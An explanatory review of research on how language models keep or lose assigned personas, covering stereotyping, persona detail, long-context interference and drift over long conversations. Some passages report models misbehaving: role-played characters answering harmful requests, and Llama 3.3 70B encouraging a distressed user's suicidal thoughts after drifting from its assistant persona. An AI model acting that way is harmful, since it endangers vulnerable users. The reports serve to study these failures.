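Homogenization and stereotyping both reduce the mean distance from 3.6 to 1.2, so a fall in mean distance cannot distinguish them. They differ in the share of variance that occupation explains (last column), which homogenization leaves at the same small value and stereotyping raises to 100%. The brusque nurse becomes as gentle as other nurses under stereotyping, and as mild as everyone else under homogenization.

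Bhattacharyya and colleagues also compared the models' answers with people's. They selected pairs of demographic groups that disagreed strongly on political opinions, moral dilemmas or website ratings, then checked whether the pairs that disagreed most in real life also disagreed most when models played them. The correlations ranged from −0.37 to 0.30, which the researchers describe as behavioural flattening.

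Correlation is a poor measure of flattening because a model that halved every disagreement would still score a perfect 1. The low figures instead suggest that the models placed disagreements between the wrong groups. Selecting only pairs with strong disagreement also narrows the range of the human data, which tends to weaken any correlation.

### Simulated populations and real people

*The Chameleon's Limit* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) came closer to separating homogenization from stereotyping. The researchers created 1,144 personas, each with 26 attributes such as age, country, politics and hobbies. Eight models played every persona as they answered a personality questionnaire, responded to 131 moral scenarios and wrote free-form self-introductions. The researchers also had questionnaire answers from 2,058 people in the United States for comparison.

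To measure clustering, they treated each set of answers as a point in space. They placed random probe points in the same region and calculated the Hopkins statistic:

H = (sum of distances from probes to the nearest persona) / (that sum + sum of distances from sampled personas to their nearest neighbour)

The clustering measure H is about 0.5 for points spread uniformly at random. It approaches 1 when personas form tight clumps, because they lie close to their neighbours while many probes fall in the gaps. People scored 0.57, and seven of the eight models scored between 0.65 and 0.91. The exception, the role-play model MiniMax-M2-Her, scored 0.50, but it produced variety that people don't have, and its answers fell near those of only 6% of the real respondents. Drawing more personas did not make any model's population resemble the human one.

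To check whether the clusters were stereotypes or arbitrary clumps, the researchers also calculated how much of the variance a persona's attributes explained. In the moral scenarios, political ideology explained at most 0.5% in any model. It would have explained much more if the models had divided the personas into liberal and conservative camps. In one of the paper's examples, Qwen3-32B's most conservative and most liberal personas both clustered on the neutral middle answer to a socially sensitive question, which resembles the assistant default more than any political stereotype.

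This is good evidence against only one stereotype. Many of the 131 scenarios may have little to do with politics, and the researchers had no human answers to them, so the right figure is unknown. The personas also differed in two dozen other ways.

On the personality questionnaire, the failure was instead exaggeration. Some profiles assigned a low, neutral or high level of a trait such as extraversion, and the models that followed these levels most faithfully also exaggerated them. Xiao and colleagues measured this with Cohen's *d*, the difference between the average scores of "high" and "low" personas divided by the typical spread within each group. It exceeded 6 in every model with a fidelity score above 0.9 and reached 13.7 in Qwen3-32B.

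The paper compares these values with differences between ordinary groups of people, which are usually 0.1 to 0.5. That comparison is too harsh, because personas labelled "high" and "low" are meant to be extreme. If people's scores follow a bell curve, the top and bottom thirds differ by a *d* of about 4. The models' values were still higher, so the models overshot the requested trait and left too little variety among personas that shared it.

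The models' in-character introductions mentioned gender 89% of the time and country 86%, but politics 57%, age 30% and social class 23%. Leaving out a trait is not necessarily a failure, since a real person might not mention their class either. But a reader of these introductions would see much more variation in gender and country than in social class.

Xiao and colleagues gave every persona 26 attributes, so their results cannot show whether personas with fewer attributes would have clustered less. Most of the models they tested were small, and none was a leading commercial model.

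### Whether detail makes a persona more accurate

Bhattacharyya and colleagues used simulated customers, or personas, to predict whether a company's social media post or marketing email would get high or low engagement, and averaged the predictions. Some personas had only an age and a gender, while others were detailed profiles of a company's ideal customers, such as a 47-year-old who plans radio networks for a national phone carrier.

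| Material | No persona | Age and gender | Generated customer profiles | Brand customer profiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing emails | 50.0% | 70.0% | 58.6% | Not tested |
| Fashion posts | 48.9% | 61.2% | 50.6% | 51.5% |
| Airline posts | 51.2% | 62.2% | 54.0% | 47.3% |
| Technology posts | 49.6% | 62.0% | 53.5% | 53.5% |

The simple personas did better in every comparison, but the two kinds of persona also represent different people. The people who like a phone company's post may not be the engineers who buy its equipment, so a varied set of ages and genders could be a better sample of the audience. Accuracy on the posts also varied from 53.8% to 63.7%, with no clear trend, when the researchers kept the traits fixed and rewrote the descriptions at six lengths. That range is about as wide as the gap between the simple personas and the generated profiles.

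*Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) seems to reach the opposite conclusion, that more detailed and realistic profiles give more realistic personalities. The researchers took five profiles written by DeepSeek-V3 and made a shorter version of each, with little more than age, gender and occupation. DeepSeek-V3 then took a 120-item personality test 300 times with each version.

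The full profiles made the personas' results easier to tell apart. The researchers pooled the results of two personas at a time, had a clustering program sort them without labels, and scored the sorting on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Most pairs were already easy to separate with the short profiles. The hardest pair's score rose from 0.08 to 0.92 with the full ones, although the distance between the two personas' average results grew only from 2.0 to 2.6. Most of the improvement came from each persona answering more consistently.

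This result and the contraction in hidden states can both be true. Two personas may move closer together and still become easier to tell apart if each one's answers scatter less. Suppose two personas start 14 units apart with a scatter of 10 each, and end 6 units apart with a scatter of 1 each. They are closer than before, but easy to tell apart because the distance between them is now six times the scatter.

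The studies still disagree in part. In four of Bai and colleagues' five pairs, the average results moved further apart when the profiles had more detail. The studies may disagree because Bai and colleagues' profiles described particular people, with their own experiences and interests, whereas the other study added the same stock paragraphs to everyone who shared a trait. Five personas and one model are too few to be sure.

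#### How the realistic profiles were made

Bai and colleagues tested the claim about realism by comparing populations of 600 personas with surveys of real people. They plotted the average of five personality traits at each age and measured the distance between the simulated and human curves.

| Profiles | What changed | Distance from the human curves |
|---|---|---|
| Model-written, from census data | Starting point | 70.3 |
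| The same profiles | Instruction to answer honestly | 63.5 |
| Model-written, as characters in a novel | Length, style and writing instructions | 51.2 |
| Characters from published fiction | Source and author | 23.8 |

The paper calls this improvement a scaling law, but the steps do not isolate the effect of detail. The second row uses the same profiles as the first. The last row uses profiles of characters invented by human authors, so a model's output may draw on its training text about those characters as well as on the prompt.

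The simulated people in the first row were too agreeable and conscientious and not neurotic enough, which is how a chat assistant tends to present itself. The novelistic profiles largely corrected neuroticism, but the extraversion curve moved further from the human one. On this evidence, a vivid life story can weaken the assistant default on some traits.

Matching an average is also a limited test. A simulated population could match the human average at every age even if all its 40-year-olds answered alike. Its curves would look realistic despite the kind of homogenization that Xiao and colleagues measured.

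### When a model writes the details

Many researchers build personas from a few census facts and let a model invent the rest. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, examined how this affects simulated opinion. They used six open models to produce about a million personas of four kinds. The simplest had only an age, sex, race and state, drawn from census data. For the second kind, a model added facts such as income and occupation, choosing from fixed categories. For the third, it also added subjective attributes such as political affiliation and leisure preferences. For the fourth, it wrote a free-form description.

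The more of each persona the model wrote, the further the simulated elections moved toward the Democrats. When Llama 3.1 70B both wrote the personas and simulated their votes, the personas based only on census data came closest to the actual 2024 result, while the freely written ones voted Democratic in every state. The same drift appeared for 2016 and 2020, even though the training text probably contained those results. Personas with more invented detail were also more likely to prefer an expensive environmentally friendly car to a cheaper ordinary one, and *La La Land* to *Transformers*.

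A simulated voter can follow its profile perfectly and still reflect the model's defaults, because they entered earlier, when the model wrote the profile. In the log-odds account, small leanings add up. If each invented detail multiplies the odds of a Democratic vote by 1.2, ten such details multiply them by about 6, which turns an even chance into 86%.

All the states moved in the same direction, so this is homogenization toward the model's own default. A regional stereotype would have pushed conservative and liberal states further apart. The writer would face a similar risk if a model filled in the brusque nurse's biography, because each invented detail might make the nurse a little gentler before the story began.

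More detail can help when the persona is a real person. *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament* (2025) found that additional information helped steer models simulating actual politicians, who probably appear in the training text. The simulated votes still leaned centre-left.

### Several traits in one task

Unlike the studies of hidden states and simulated populations, *AgentPersonaBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) directly tests whether an agent still acts on a particular trait when it has many others. Its 2,460 tasks cover 867 traits, and no task mentions the trait it tests. For example, an agent whose profile includes a vegan diet has to order a meal, and a program checks whether the order contains animal products.

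Some tasks test one trait and others test several. In one task that tests several, the agent has to write a function as a programmer who writes no comments, indents by two spaces and avoids code that catches errors. The function passes only if it shows all three habits. The median model passed 72.7% of tasks that test only a sports-related trait, compared with 44.4% of tasks that test such a trait along with others. For traits related to culture, the figures were 85.5% and 52.2%.

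Every agent received a complete profile with hundreds of attributes, even when the task tested only one, so these figures do not compare short personas with long ones. The 44.4% is the share of tasks in which every check passed, not the pass rate for the sports trait. An agent that kept its interest in football but not its favourite food would count as a failure.

Requiring a response to pass several checks lowers the overall pass rate because the individual rates multiply, as with any list of constraints. The paper describes the multi-trait tasks as testing three traits, but its totals imply an average of just over two checks per task. The table shows the overall pass rate expected in each case if the checks are independent.

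| | One trait | Expected for two | Expected for three | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sports, median model | 72.7% | 52.9% | 38.4% | 44.4% |
| Culture, median model | 85.5% | 73.1% | 62.5% | 52.2% |
| All traits, GPT-5.6 Luna | 72.1% | 52.0% | 37.5% | 40.8% |
| All traits, GPT-6 Astra | 83.6% | 69.9% | 58.4% | 80.6% |

Multiplication could explain most or all of the drop for sports. It explains less of the drop for culture, but a task that tests a cultural trait may also test a harder trait of another kind. GPT-6 Astra did much better than multiplication predicts, perhaps because its successes tend to occur together, as do its failures, or because some of the combined traits are easier.

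Partial credit avoids most of this problem. On the multi-trait tasks, GPT-6 Sol passed every check in 69.8% of cases but earned 82.5% of the available credit on average. It earned almost the same share, 82.6%, on single-trait tasks, so there is no sign that it kept each trait less often. The weaker GPT-6 Luna earned 65.6% of the credit, compared with 74.4% on single-trait tasks. Combining traits might have caused this drop, or its multi-trait tasks might have been harder for other reasons. As Huang and colleagues point out, only matched versions of the same scenario could show which.

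The benchmark provides cleaner evidence about the effect of a parallel task. For 140 scenarios, six OpenAI models played the same persona with the same trait in a questionnaire and in a desktop program operated by clicking and typing. All six did worse in the program, by 24 percentage points for GPT-6 Luna but only 5 for GPT-6 Astra, which is within the margin of error. Some of these failures may be misplaced clicks, since the two settings also differ in how an agent carries out its choice.

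Only a few examples show what replaced a lost trait. In one task, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 played a persona sceptical of social media who had to choose apps for a new device. Both operated the interface correctly but chose photo-sharing and public feed apps. Other agents, playing schoolchildren, solved problems with formal algebra. The app choices look typical of an ordinary person and the algebra looks like an assistant's usual competence, so both could be reversions to a default, but neither is clearly a social stereotype.

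### What a persona costs other constraints

A persona also makes it harder for the model to follow the rest of the prompt. In *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026) took requests from real conversations in which users had assigned the model a role, such as data scientist or cardiologist. They wrote each request with and without the role and gave both versions the same checkable constraints, such as a required number of sentences or a fixed closing phrase.

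The role reduced strict compliance in all eight models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost 17 percentage points, GPT-5.4 lost 20, and Gemini 3 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B lost about 30 each. Strict compliance requires a response to meet every constraint at once, so the loss for an individual constraint may be smaller.

With a role, the odds of full compliance were about an eighth of the odds without one, both before and after the researchers adjusted for answer length. Length therefore explains little of the effect, even though an expert has more to say and so more chances to break a rule.

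The model may instead adopt habits associated with the role. In the paper's example, a prompt asked for a clinical guideline with its title in double angle brackets. The model complied when it had no role, but used an ordinary heading when it was assigned the role of a cardiologist. Across the experiment, compliance fell more for constraints on an answer's content than for constraints on its outer structure. Most models also gave deeper expert content with a role, so they often adopted the persona while failing to follow other instructions.

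Each role in this experiment was one short phrase, so the loss can occur without a long list of traits. Nobody has measured whether the loss grows as a persona becomes more detailed. For the writer's brief, the result suggests checking whether the thirty other requirements soften the nurse's character and whether a vivid portrayal of the nurse makes the story exceed 900 words.

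## Long contexts and what the model already believes

Long lists, second tasks and detailed personas all give a model more to do. A long context, such as two novels pasted above the one line about the nurse, may add no work. But the extra text might still weaken that line's effect, and the model might then write the nurse it would have written by default.

### How a line in the context loses influence

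The line about the nurse stays in the context however much text the writer adds, but its share of the model's attention can shrink. An attention head gives each earlier token a score for its relevance to the next prediction, then converts the scores into shares that add up to 1. If the line were a single token with score *s*, among other tokens with scores *s_j*, its share would be

share = e^s / (e^s + sum of all e^(s_j))

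If every token of the novels scored 10 lower than the line, the line would get 96% of the attention among a thousand such tokens, but only 41% among 32,000. To keep 96% among 32,000 tokens, it would need a lead of about 13.5. *Let's (not) just put things in Context* (2025) proves that, in the worst case, the necessary lead grows with the logarithm of the context's length. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) attributes failures to find the right document among a million tokens to this spreading of attention.

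A competing line with the same attention score as the correct line takes half of the attention, however short the context is. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (Liu, 2026) compared the effects of context length and competing lines in five open models with at most 3 billion parameters. Each context contained a line such as "The secret code of the river is 4821", and the model had to give the code. When the rest of the context was random words, random numbers or one repeated sentence, Qwen2.5-1.5B gave the right code 96% to 100% of the time, even with 32,000 tokens. When similar lines about codes filled the same space, its accuracy fell to 11% to 21%.

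Almost all of the loss in accuracy came from lines that gave the river a different code. In contexts of up to 2,048 tokens, accuracy was at least 97% when the similar lines were all about other things, and between 25% and 52% when at least one gave a second code for the river. But the prompt didn't indicate which code was right, so even a perfect reader would have had to guess. The experiment is therefore better evidence that neutral text does little harm than that conflicting text does a lot of harm.

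How well models use information also depends on where it appears. Kutomanov summarises earlier work in which models used information best from the very beginning or end of a long input, and worst from the middle. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) derives this weakness from the models' structure and finds it before training starts. In the small model it examined, the weakness grew over the first hundred training steps.

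Newer models have only partly overcome the problem. *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) tested nine recent models on a reasoning problem placed at different points in a long context. Three of the four newest models did about as well with the problem in the middle of 64,000 tokens as at the end when the surrounding text consisted of solved problems. All four still did worse with it in the middle when the surrounding text contained only unsolved questions.

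#### Finding a line and using it

In these retrieval tests, the question repeats words from the line the model needs, such as "river" and "secret code". Kutomanov also describes NoLiMa, a benchmark without this overlap, in which the model has to connect the question to the line by meaning. At 32,000 tokens, 11 of the 13 models tested scored less than half their short-input scores, and GPT-4o fell from 99.3% to 69.7%. Keeping the nurse brusque is more like NoLiMa, because a scene in which he changes a dressing may contain no word linked to "brusque".

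A model can also find the relevant text and still fail to use it. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, put unrelated essays between the facts of a problem and the question about them. In contexts of 30,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B could recite 970 of 1,000 exam problems word for word, but its accuracy in answering them was 24.2% lower than without the essays.

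Du and colleagues attribute such losses to length itself, because accuracy also fell when they replaced the essays with blank spaces or hid the extra tokens from the model's attention. Liu disputes the hidden-token test. In the secret-code task, hiding 32,000 tokens of neutral text cut accuracy to 52%, although the same text did not lower accuracy when visible. Hiding tokens leaves a long gap in the position numbers, and such gaps don't occur in training.

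Blank spaces are also unusual input, so length may not be the only reason they lower accuracy. Qwen2.5-1.5B answered 59.1% of exam questions correctly when given only the question, 57.5% with about 4,000 tokens of neutral text added and 36.0% with as many spaces. The essays were ordinary prose, so this objection doesn't apply to them, and length may still harm reasoning more than it harms retrieval. Larger commercial models lost less accuracy in Du and colleagues' tests. With 30,000 spaces, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 1 percentage point on exam questions and 7 on arithmetic word problems.

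### Interference from earlier versions

Long working documents often contain several versions of the same thing. The writer's notes might describe the nurse as a gentle woman in one draft and a brusque man in the next. When older information disrupts recall of newer information, psychologists call it *proactive interference*. Wang and Sun (2025) tested a simple form of this problem in *Unable to Forget*. The model must report the latest value, so the task has a clear right answer, unlike the test with two codes for the river.

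Each model read a stream that updated 46 categories, such as "visual art" and "landform", with a new word between 3 and 400 times each. It then had to give the last word for every category. Accuracy fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of updates, and many models ended close to zero. With few updates, the wrong answers were usually words that came just before the last one. As updates increased, they came from further back, and eventually many had never appeared in the stream. Telling models to forget the earlier words helped only a little.

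More updates also made the stream longer, so Wang and Sun ran a second experiment at a fixed length. All 46 categories received the same number of updates, but the number the model had to report varied. Llama 4 Maverick was almost perfect when reporting two categories and scored below 5% when reporting all 46, a decline that length can't explain. But the experiment varied how many answers the model had to give, not how many old values competed with each one, so it is closer to a test of instruction count.

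In the first experiment, larger open models resisted interference better than smaller ones, but context window size made no significant difference. A model that accepts very long documents may therefore still confuse two drafts of the same character.

Such confusion could easily look like a stereotype. A gentle female nurse in a story may come from the model's training or from the writer's own first draft. The writer could check by removing the old draft from the context and generating the stories again.

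### When a passage contradicts what the model learned

The secret codes were arbitrary, so the models had no learned answer to fall back on. In *Harnessing the Unseen*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when models do have a learned answer. They asked each model several versions of each question, such as what a named person does for a living, and kept the questions it always answered the same way. This gave 300 examples each for Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B.

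For each question, the model received either a passage that agreed with its learned answer or one that gave a different answer. The researchers then varied only the length of the context, by adding more or less irrelevant text.

Both models followed the passage more often when it agreed with what they had learned. This congruence gap for facts grew as the context got longer, reaching 10 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B. When the passage contradicted the learned answer, longer contexts also made the models more likely to give the learned answer. Of all the experiments on length, this one comes closest to showing reversion, because it records which answer the models gave instead of the requested one.

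As in the forgetting model, the gap could widen without the learned answers becoming stronger. The language model always gave the learned answer when it had no passage, so losing track of one passage in ten would alone produce a 10-point gap.

Some of the passages also didn't contradict the learned answers. In the example Fu and colleagues give, the learned answer is that Wang Nan plays table tennis, and the passage describes a speed skater with the same name. A model that answers "table tennis player" may have failed to use the passage or may have interpreted the question as being about the more famous person.

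The scoring counted only answers that matched the passage or the learned answer, so it left out refusals and answers taken from the irrelevant text. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that such failures are common in more recent systems. On long search tasks, four flagship models gave up or offered uncertain wrong answers well before their context windows were full.

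#### A trade-off between context and memory

Fu and colleagues also tried STRING, a method that changes how a model represents the positions of distant tokens so that it can find them more easily. The models became better at questions whose answers were in the context, but worse at questions whose correct answers they had learned in training, because they were more likely to take a wrong answer from the irrelevant text. The weighing model would predict this result, since strengthening the evidence in the context makes a model less likely to give its default answer.

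Some questions require a model to use both what it learned in training and what the text says. In another of their tests, Fu and colleagues hid a sentence about an author's favourite thing in a long text, then asked for the favourite thing of "the person who wrote" a certain book. The model had to recall the author's name before it could find the sentence. With three similar sentences about other authors in the text, Llama 3.1 8B scored 67%, compared with 99% when the question did not require recalling the name. Qwen2.5-72B scored 98% on the harder version.

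#### Newer models do not all shift the same way

Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, ran a similar test on 31 open models. A typical prompt stated that the capital of Poland is London, then asked for the capital of Poland. Some prompts had 128 tokens about plant cells between the statement and the question.

| Model | Change in answers that followed the false statement |
|---|---|
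| Pythia 2.8B | +63.8 points |
| Ministral-3 8B, reasoning version | +22.8 points |
| Qwen3 1.7B | +18.2 points |
| Qwen3 4B | −28.2 points |
| Ministral-3 3B, base version | −38.8 points |

The unrelated text made some models return to the learned capital and made others abandon it. The wording of the question had a larger effect. After the same false statement, Qwen3 14B never answered the ordinary question with the real capital, but gave it 95% of the time when the prompt ended with "Of course, the capital of Poland is". A 128-token passage is very short, so this experiment tests separation more than length.

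Training may explain part of the variation between models. In *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch*, Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026) trained Qwen3 models on exam questions, each with eight documents. None, four or all of the documents were from the same field as the question. Models trained with relevant documents did better when the test documents supported the right answer, but worse when the test had no documents or had documents that supported a wrong answer.

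Developers now train models on much longer and richer contexts than they did a few years ago, so current models may rely more on the context than the two models Fu and colleagues tested. If so, they could revert less often as the context grows, but nobody appears to have repeated the experiment on a current flagship model.

Recent models still have trouble when a text conflicts with facts they have learned. *MemoReason* (2026) replaced names in documents with invented ones and tested how well models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, reasoned about the text. Accuracy fell when every name was invented. Mixing real and invented names caused further difficulty, which the paper attributes to conflict between the text and what the models knew about the real names.

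### When the context wins

Current models do not usually ignore context that contradicts a fact they have learned. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, asked five models 450 questions, such as who directed a certain film, and paired each question with one sentence that gave a false answer. The table gives the share of answers that followed the false sentence. The last two columns come from a smaller set of 100 questions.

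| Model | Sentence shown at once | Model had already answered | Told to use only the document | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 84% | 100% | 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 85% | 100% | 8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98% | 96% | 100% | 12% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 85% | 73% | 100% | 51% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96% | 53% | 100% | 71% |

Jeripity Venkata divides such conflicts into three regimes. In the first, a document appears before the question, and most models follow it. The fact's familiarity to the model makes little difference. In the second, the model has already given its own answer, and familiarity matters more. GPT-5.5 switched to the false answer for 95% of obscure facts and 71% of well-known ones. In the third, the prompt specifies which source to trust, and this instruction had the largest effect.

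Telling a model which source to use does not always make it rely on that source. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) gave models passages that agreed with their learned answer, contradicted it plausibly or contradicted it absurdly. One absurd passage said that a dance party made the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars. When GPT-5.2 was told to answer from the passage alone, its accuracy was about 31 percentage points lower with absurd passages than with passages that agreed with its learned answer.

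When the model had to answer from its own knowledge, plausible passages that contradicted that knowledge lowered its accuracy more than absurd ones did. Its accuracy was 89% with passages that agreed with what it knew, 72% with absurd ones and 34% with plausible ones. Conflict made little difference when the model only had to copy out a sentence.

These prompts were all short, so the results show how models weigh context against memory before length has any effect. They suggest that a model is likely to follow a request for a male nurse when the prompt is short. The request tells the model what to write, much like "use only the document", and a brusque male nurse in a story is not a false claim that conflicts with what the model has learned.

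### From facts to stereotypes

No published study appears to have tested stereotypes in long neutral text. The closest is Contextual StereoSet, in which Basu and Chakraborty varied the prompt's framing but not its length. The claim that long contexts bring back stereotypes is therefore an inference from Fu and colleagues' results about facts.

The comparison has some basis, since facts and stereotypes both come from patterns in the training text, but they differ in ways that could change the result. Fu and colleagues chose questions that the model always answered the same way, while a model may already write some nurses as men without being asked to. Later training also encourages correct facts and discourages many stereotypes. A model that lost track of the line about the nurse in a long context might therefore fall back on the assistant default and write the nurse as a patient man.

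The content of the text around the request would also matter. Two novels full of gentle nurses would add dozens of descriptions that compete with the nurse in the request, while two novels about sailors may not affect how the model portrays that nurse. To test the effect of length alone, the added text would have to leave out nurses, hospitals and anyone who is kind to the sick.

### Bias that the context brings in

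A long history can make a model more biased even if nothing from training resurfaces. *How Implicit Bias Accumulates and Propagates in LLM Long-term Memory* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied models with a memory system, software that stores past exchanges and adds relevant ones to later prompts. A simulated user asked ordinary exam questions over 100 turns. In some conditions, up to three in ten of the questions were set inside a biased story, such as a complaint that blamed a setback on a particular group.

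Every 20 turns, the model scored people who differed only in a social attribute such as race, age or religion. For example, it estimated what salary a candidate should receive on a scale from 0 to 100. Ma and colleagues measured bias as the standard deviation of the groups' average scores. With two groups, this is half the difference between their averages.

When the rate of biased stories was highest, DeepSeek-V3.1's bias rose by 5.65 points over 80 turns with a memory system called Mem0. For two groups, that rise would widen the gap between them by about 11 points. With Letta, another memory system, the model's bias rose by only 1.72 points. Bias stayed almost flat in GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash and the small Llama 3.2 3B. Llama's result may be because it makes less use of its context.

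Ma and colleagues also report that bias spread between subjects. When they injected one kind of bias, other kinds increased in 70% of the combinations they tested, though about half would increase by chance if nothing spread. Stories about age often reduced the other biases, possibly because they focused the model on speed and efficiency.

More history does not always add more bias. *AMEL* (2026) tested how earlier messages affect a model's judgements and found that the shift was no larger after 50 turns than after five. This experiment differs in many ways from Ma and colleagues', but the content of the history matters in both. Ma and colleagues' memory systems also retrieve only selected exchanges, so a longer history may not make the prompt much longer.

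Clearing the memory would separate the two sources of bias. If the model's scores return to where they were before the first biased story, the bias came from the stored exchanges. Any bias that remains was there from the start, and shortening the history would not remove it.

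## Long conversations and the direction of drift

Suppose the writer asks a model to play the brusque nurse in a chat instead of writing a story about him. If the nurse has softened by the hundredth message, the model may have returned to its assistant manner, moved toward the stereotype of a gentle nurse, or picked up the writer's tone. All three are forms of *persona drift*, a change in how well a model keeps its assigned or usual persona over a conversation, in whatever direction. To tell them apart, researchers have to measure both how far the replies have moved from the persona and what they have come to resemble.

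### Characters that turn into assistants

Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Personas?*, gave seven models descriptions of eight fictional characters. The characters included Gaston, the vain hunter who pursues Belle; the vampire Lestat de Lioncourt; and HAL 9000, a spaceship computer that turns on its crew. Each description stayed in the system prompt throughout, with an instruction to remain in character. For comparison, the researchers ran every model without a persona.

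Each conversation lasted 102 rounds, each made up of one user message and one reply. In the interview conversations, the user asked the character about childhood memories, fears and favourite food. In the task conversations, the user sent requests that real people had made to chatbots, such as asking for a shortbread recipe or a plan for a four-day trip to Lyon.

The researchers cut each conversation at ten evenly spaced points, from no history to the full history, and asked the same test questions at each point so that differences between early and late questions could not cause the change. The questions covered the character's personality and background, general tasks, formatting rules and harmful requests.

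The models stayed in character less well as the conversations went on. A judge model rated their replies within the conversations for knowledge of the character, style and staying in role, and all three ratings fell. On a personality test, the models' answers moved away from the character's profile and toward the answers the same model gave with no persona. Even the longest conversations fitted inside the models' context windows, so the description of the character was still available to them at the end.

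The wording of the replies changed in the same direction. A program searched for word patterns that distinguished replies in character from replies without a persona. For Gemini 2.5 Flash playing Gaston, one such pattern was "Gaston" with "fights", while the words "As an AI" marked the model without a persona. With longer conversation histories, the characters' patterns became rarer and the no-persona patterns more common. After the full conversations, the program found 41% fewer patterns that distinguished the two kinds of reply.

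Larger models lost less of the character than smaller ones, but the loss was still significant in the largest. All seven models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may stay in character longer.

#### Refusals move too

Models playing characters at first answered more harmful requests than the same models without a persona. As the conversation grew, they refused more of these requests, and their refusal rate approached the no-persona rate. With no prior conversation, Gemma 3 27B answered as Lestat when asked how to cause a victim the most pain. After 102 rounds, it refused. The refusal results are the most trustworthy because the judge agreed with a human rater on 98% of a sample, compared with 58% for the quality of answers to general tasks.

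The models playing characters began by refusing harmless requests more often than the no-persona models did, and in the interview conversations they refused even more of them over time. If they had only been returning to their default behaviour, their refusal rate should have fallen.

#### Why tasks do more damage

The ratings for knowledge, style and staying in role fell further in the task conversations than in the interviews, even when the researchers compared conversations with the same number of tokens. A model can answer a request for a shortbread recipe without drawing on the character, so the persona competes with the task. Interviews also fill the context with answers about Gaston's life and opinions, while task conversations fill it with recipes and itineraries. However, performance on questions about the character's own background fell about equally after both kinds of conversation.

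The models reverted to the assistant default here, and nothing suggests a return to a social stereotype. A stereotype of hunters would have kept Gaston rugged and boastful. If a male nurse character became gentler, either the stereotype of nurses or the assistant default could explain it, but if he stayed a man and began to offer balanced advice in bullet points, the assistant default would be the likelier explanation.

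Most of the eight characters are vain, scheming, sarcastic or dangerous, so their manner contradicts the assistant default. A model could lose the description of a kind and patient tutor without much visible change, because that description agrees with the default. The characters are also famous, so the training text can help a model play them. An invented nurse has no such support and might fade sooner, though the experiment did not include invented characters.

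### Assistants that drift away

Drift can also run in the opposite direction. Lu and colleagues gave three models no persona and had other models play the user in conversations of up to 15 turns. They ran 100 conversations on each of four subjects for every pairing of model and simulated user.

Each reply's score is its position on the Assistant Axis. The axis is the difference between a model's average internal activations when it answers as itself and when it plays hundreds of other roles, such as a jester or an oracle. A low score therefore means that the activations resemble those of a role.

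The models stayed within their usual range in conversations about coding and writing, but all three moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI. In one conversation with a simulated user in distress, Llama 3.3 70B eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts.

Where a reply fell on the axis depended more on the latest user message than on the position of the model's previous reply. The message's meaning alone explained 53% to 77% of the variation in that position, but only 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its last reply. Requests for a checklist, a technical explanation or an edit kept models near the assistant end. Emotional disclosures, demands to describe inner experience and requests to write in a particular voice moved them away. Much of the apparent drift may therefore come from users whose messages grow more personal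 as they talk. If so, a request to fix a spreadsheet in the middle of a therapy-like conversation should bring the model most of the way back to the assistant end.

Moving away from the assistant can lead to different characters. Pushing the activations far in that direction along the axis made Llama and Gemma write mystical, poetic prose, while Qwen often invented a human life for itself, including a birthplace. The angel and demon characters are about equally far from the assistant, but models gave more harmful answers to the next question after playing the demon than after playing the angel.

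This kind of drift could increase stereotyping, because the assistant default suppresses some stereotypes. A model that has drifted far from that default might portray nurses in a way closer to its training text. Lu and colleagues measured harmful answers, not social stereotypes, so this idea is untested.

### An apparent conflict over coding

Coding requests held the assistant persona steady, and *CONTEXTECHO* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it also stays steady over long coding sessions. The study used 57 real sessions from 29 volunteers with the coding agents Claude Code and Codex CLI. The longest sessions ran to thousands of agent steps.

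The researchers copied a coding session at a chosen point and told the model to set the work aside and answer one unrelated question, such as what its favourite programming language was. They discarded the copy afterwards so one question could not affect the next. For comparison, the model answered the same question after meaningless filler of the same length and structure.

A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 3 for how closely it matched a typical assistant's manner. An answer that disclaimed any preference scored high, and one that praised Python for its instant feedback scored low. The table shows results for some of the 23 models that answered after parts of one 1,242-turn session. The gap is the score after filler minus the score after the real session.

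| Model | After filler | After the real session | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.23 | 1.40 | 0.83 |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.63 | 1.98 | 0.65 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.73 | 1.35 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.62 | 2.65 | −0.03 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.88 | 0.93 | −0.05 |

Seventeen of the 23 models had a gap of at least 0.30. Opus 4.1 scored only 0.88 after the filler, so its score had little room to fall and it may only look stable. Llama's score had plenty of room to fall but did not change. Among models tested in September 2026, Claude Opus 5 had a gap of 1.20, Claude Fable 5.1 had a gap of 0.16, and GPT-6 had almost none.

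Across the 57 sessions, the shift was already present at the first point measured, about a tenth of the way through, and then shrank slightly. It also persisted after compaction, in which the software replaces the older part of a session with a summary. The models still described themselves as AI systems when asked who they were, so the change was in how freely they expressed tastes and experiences.

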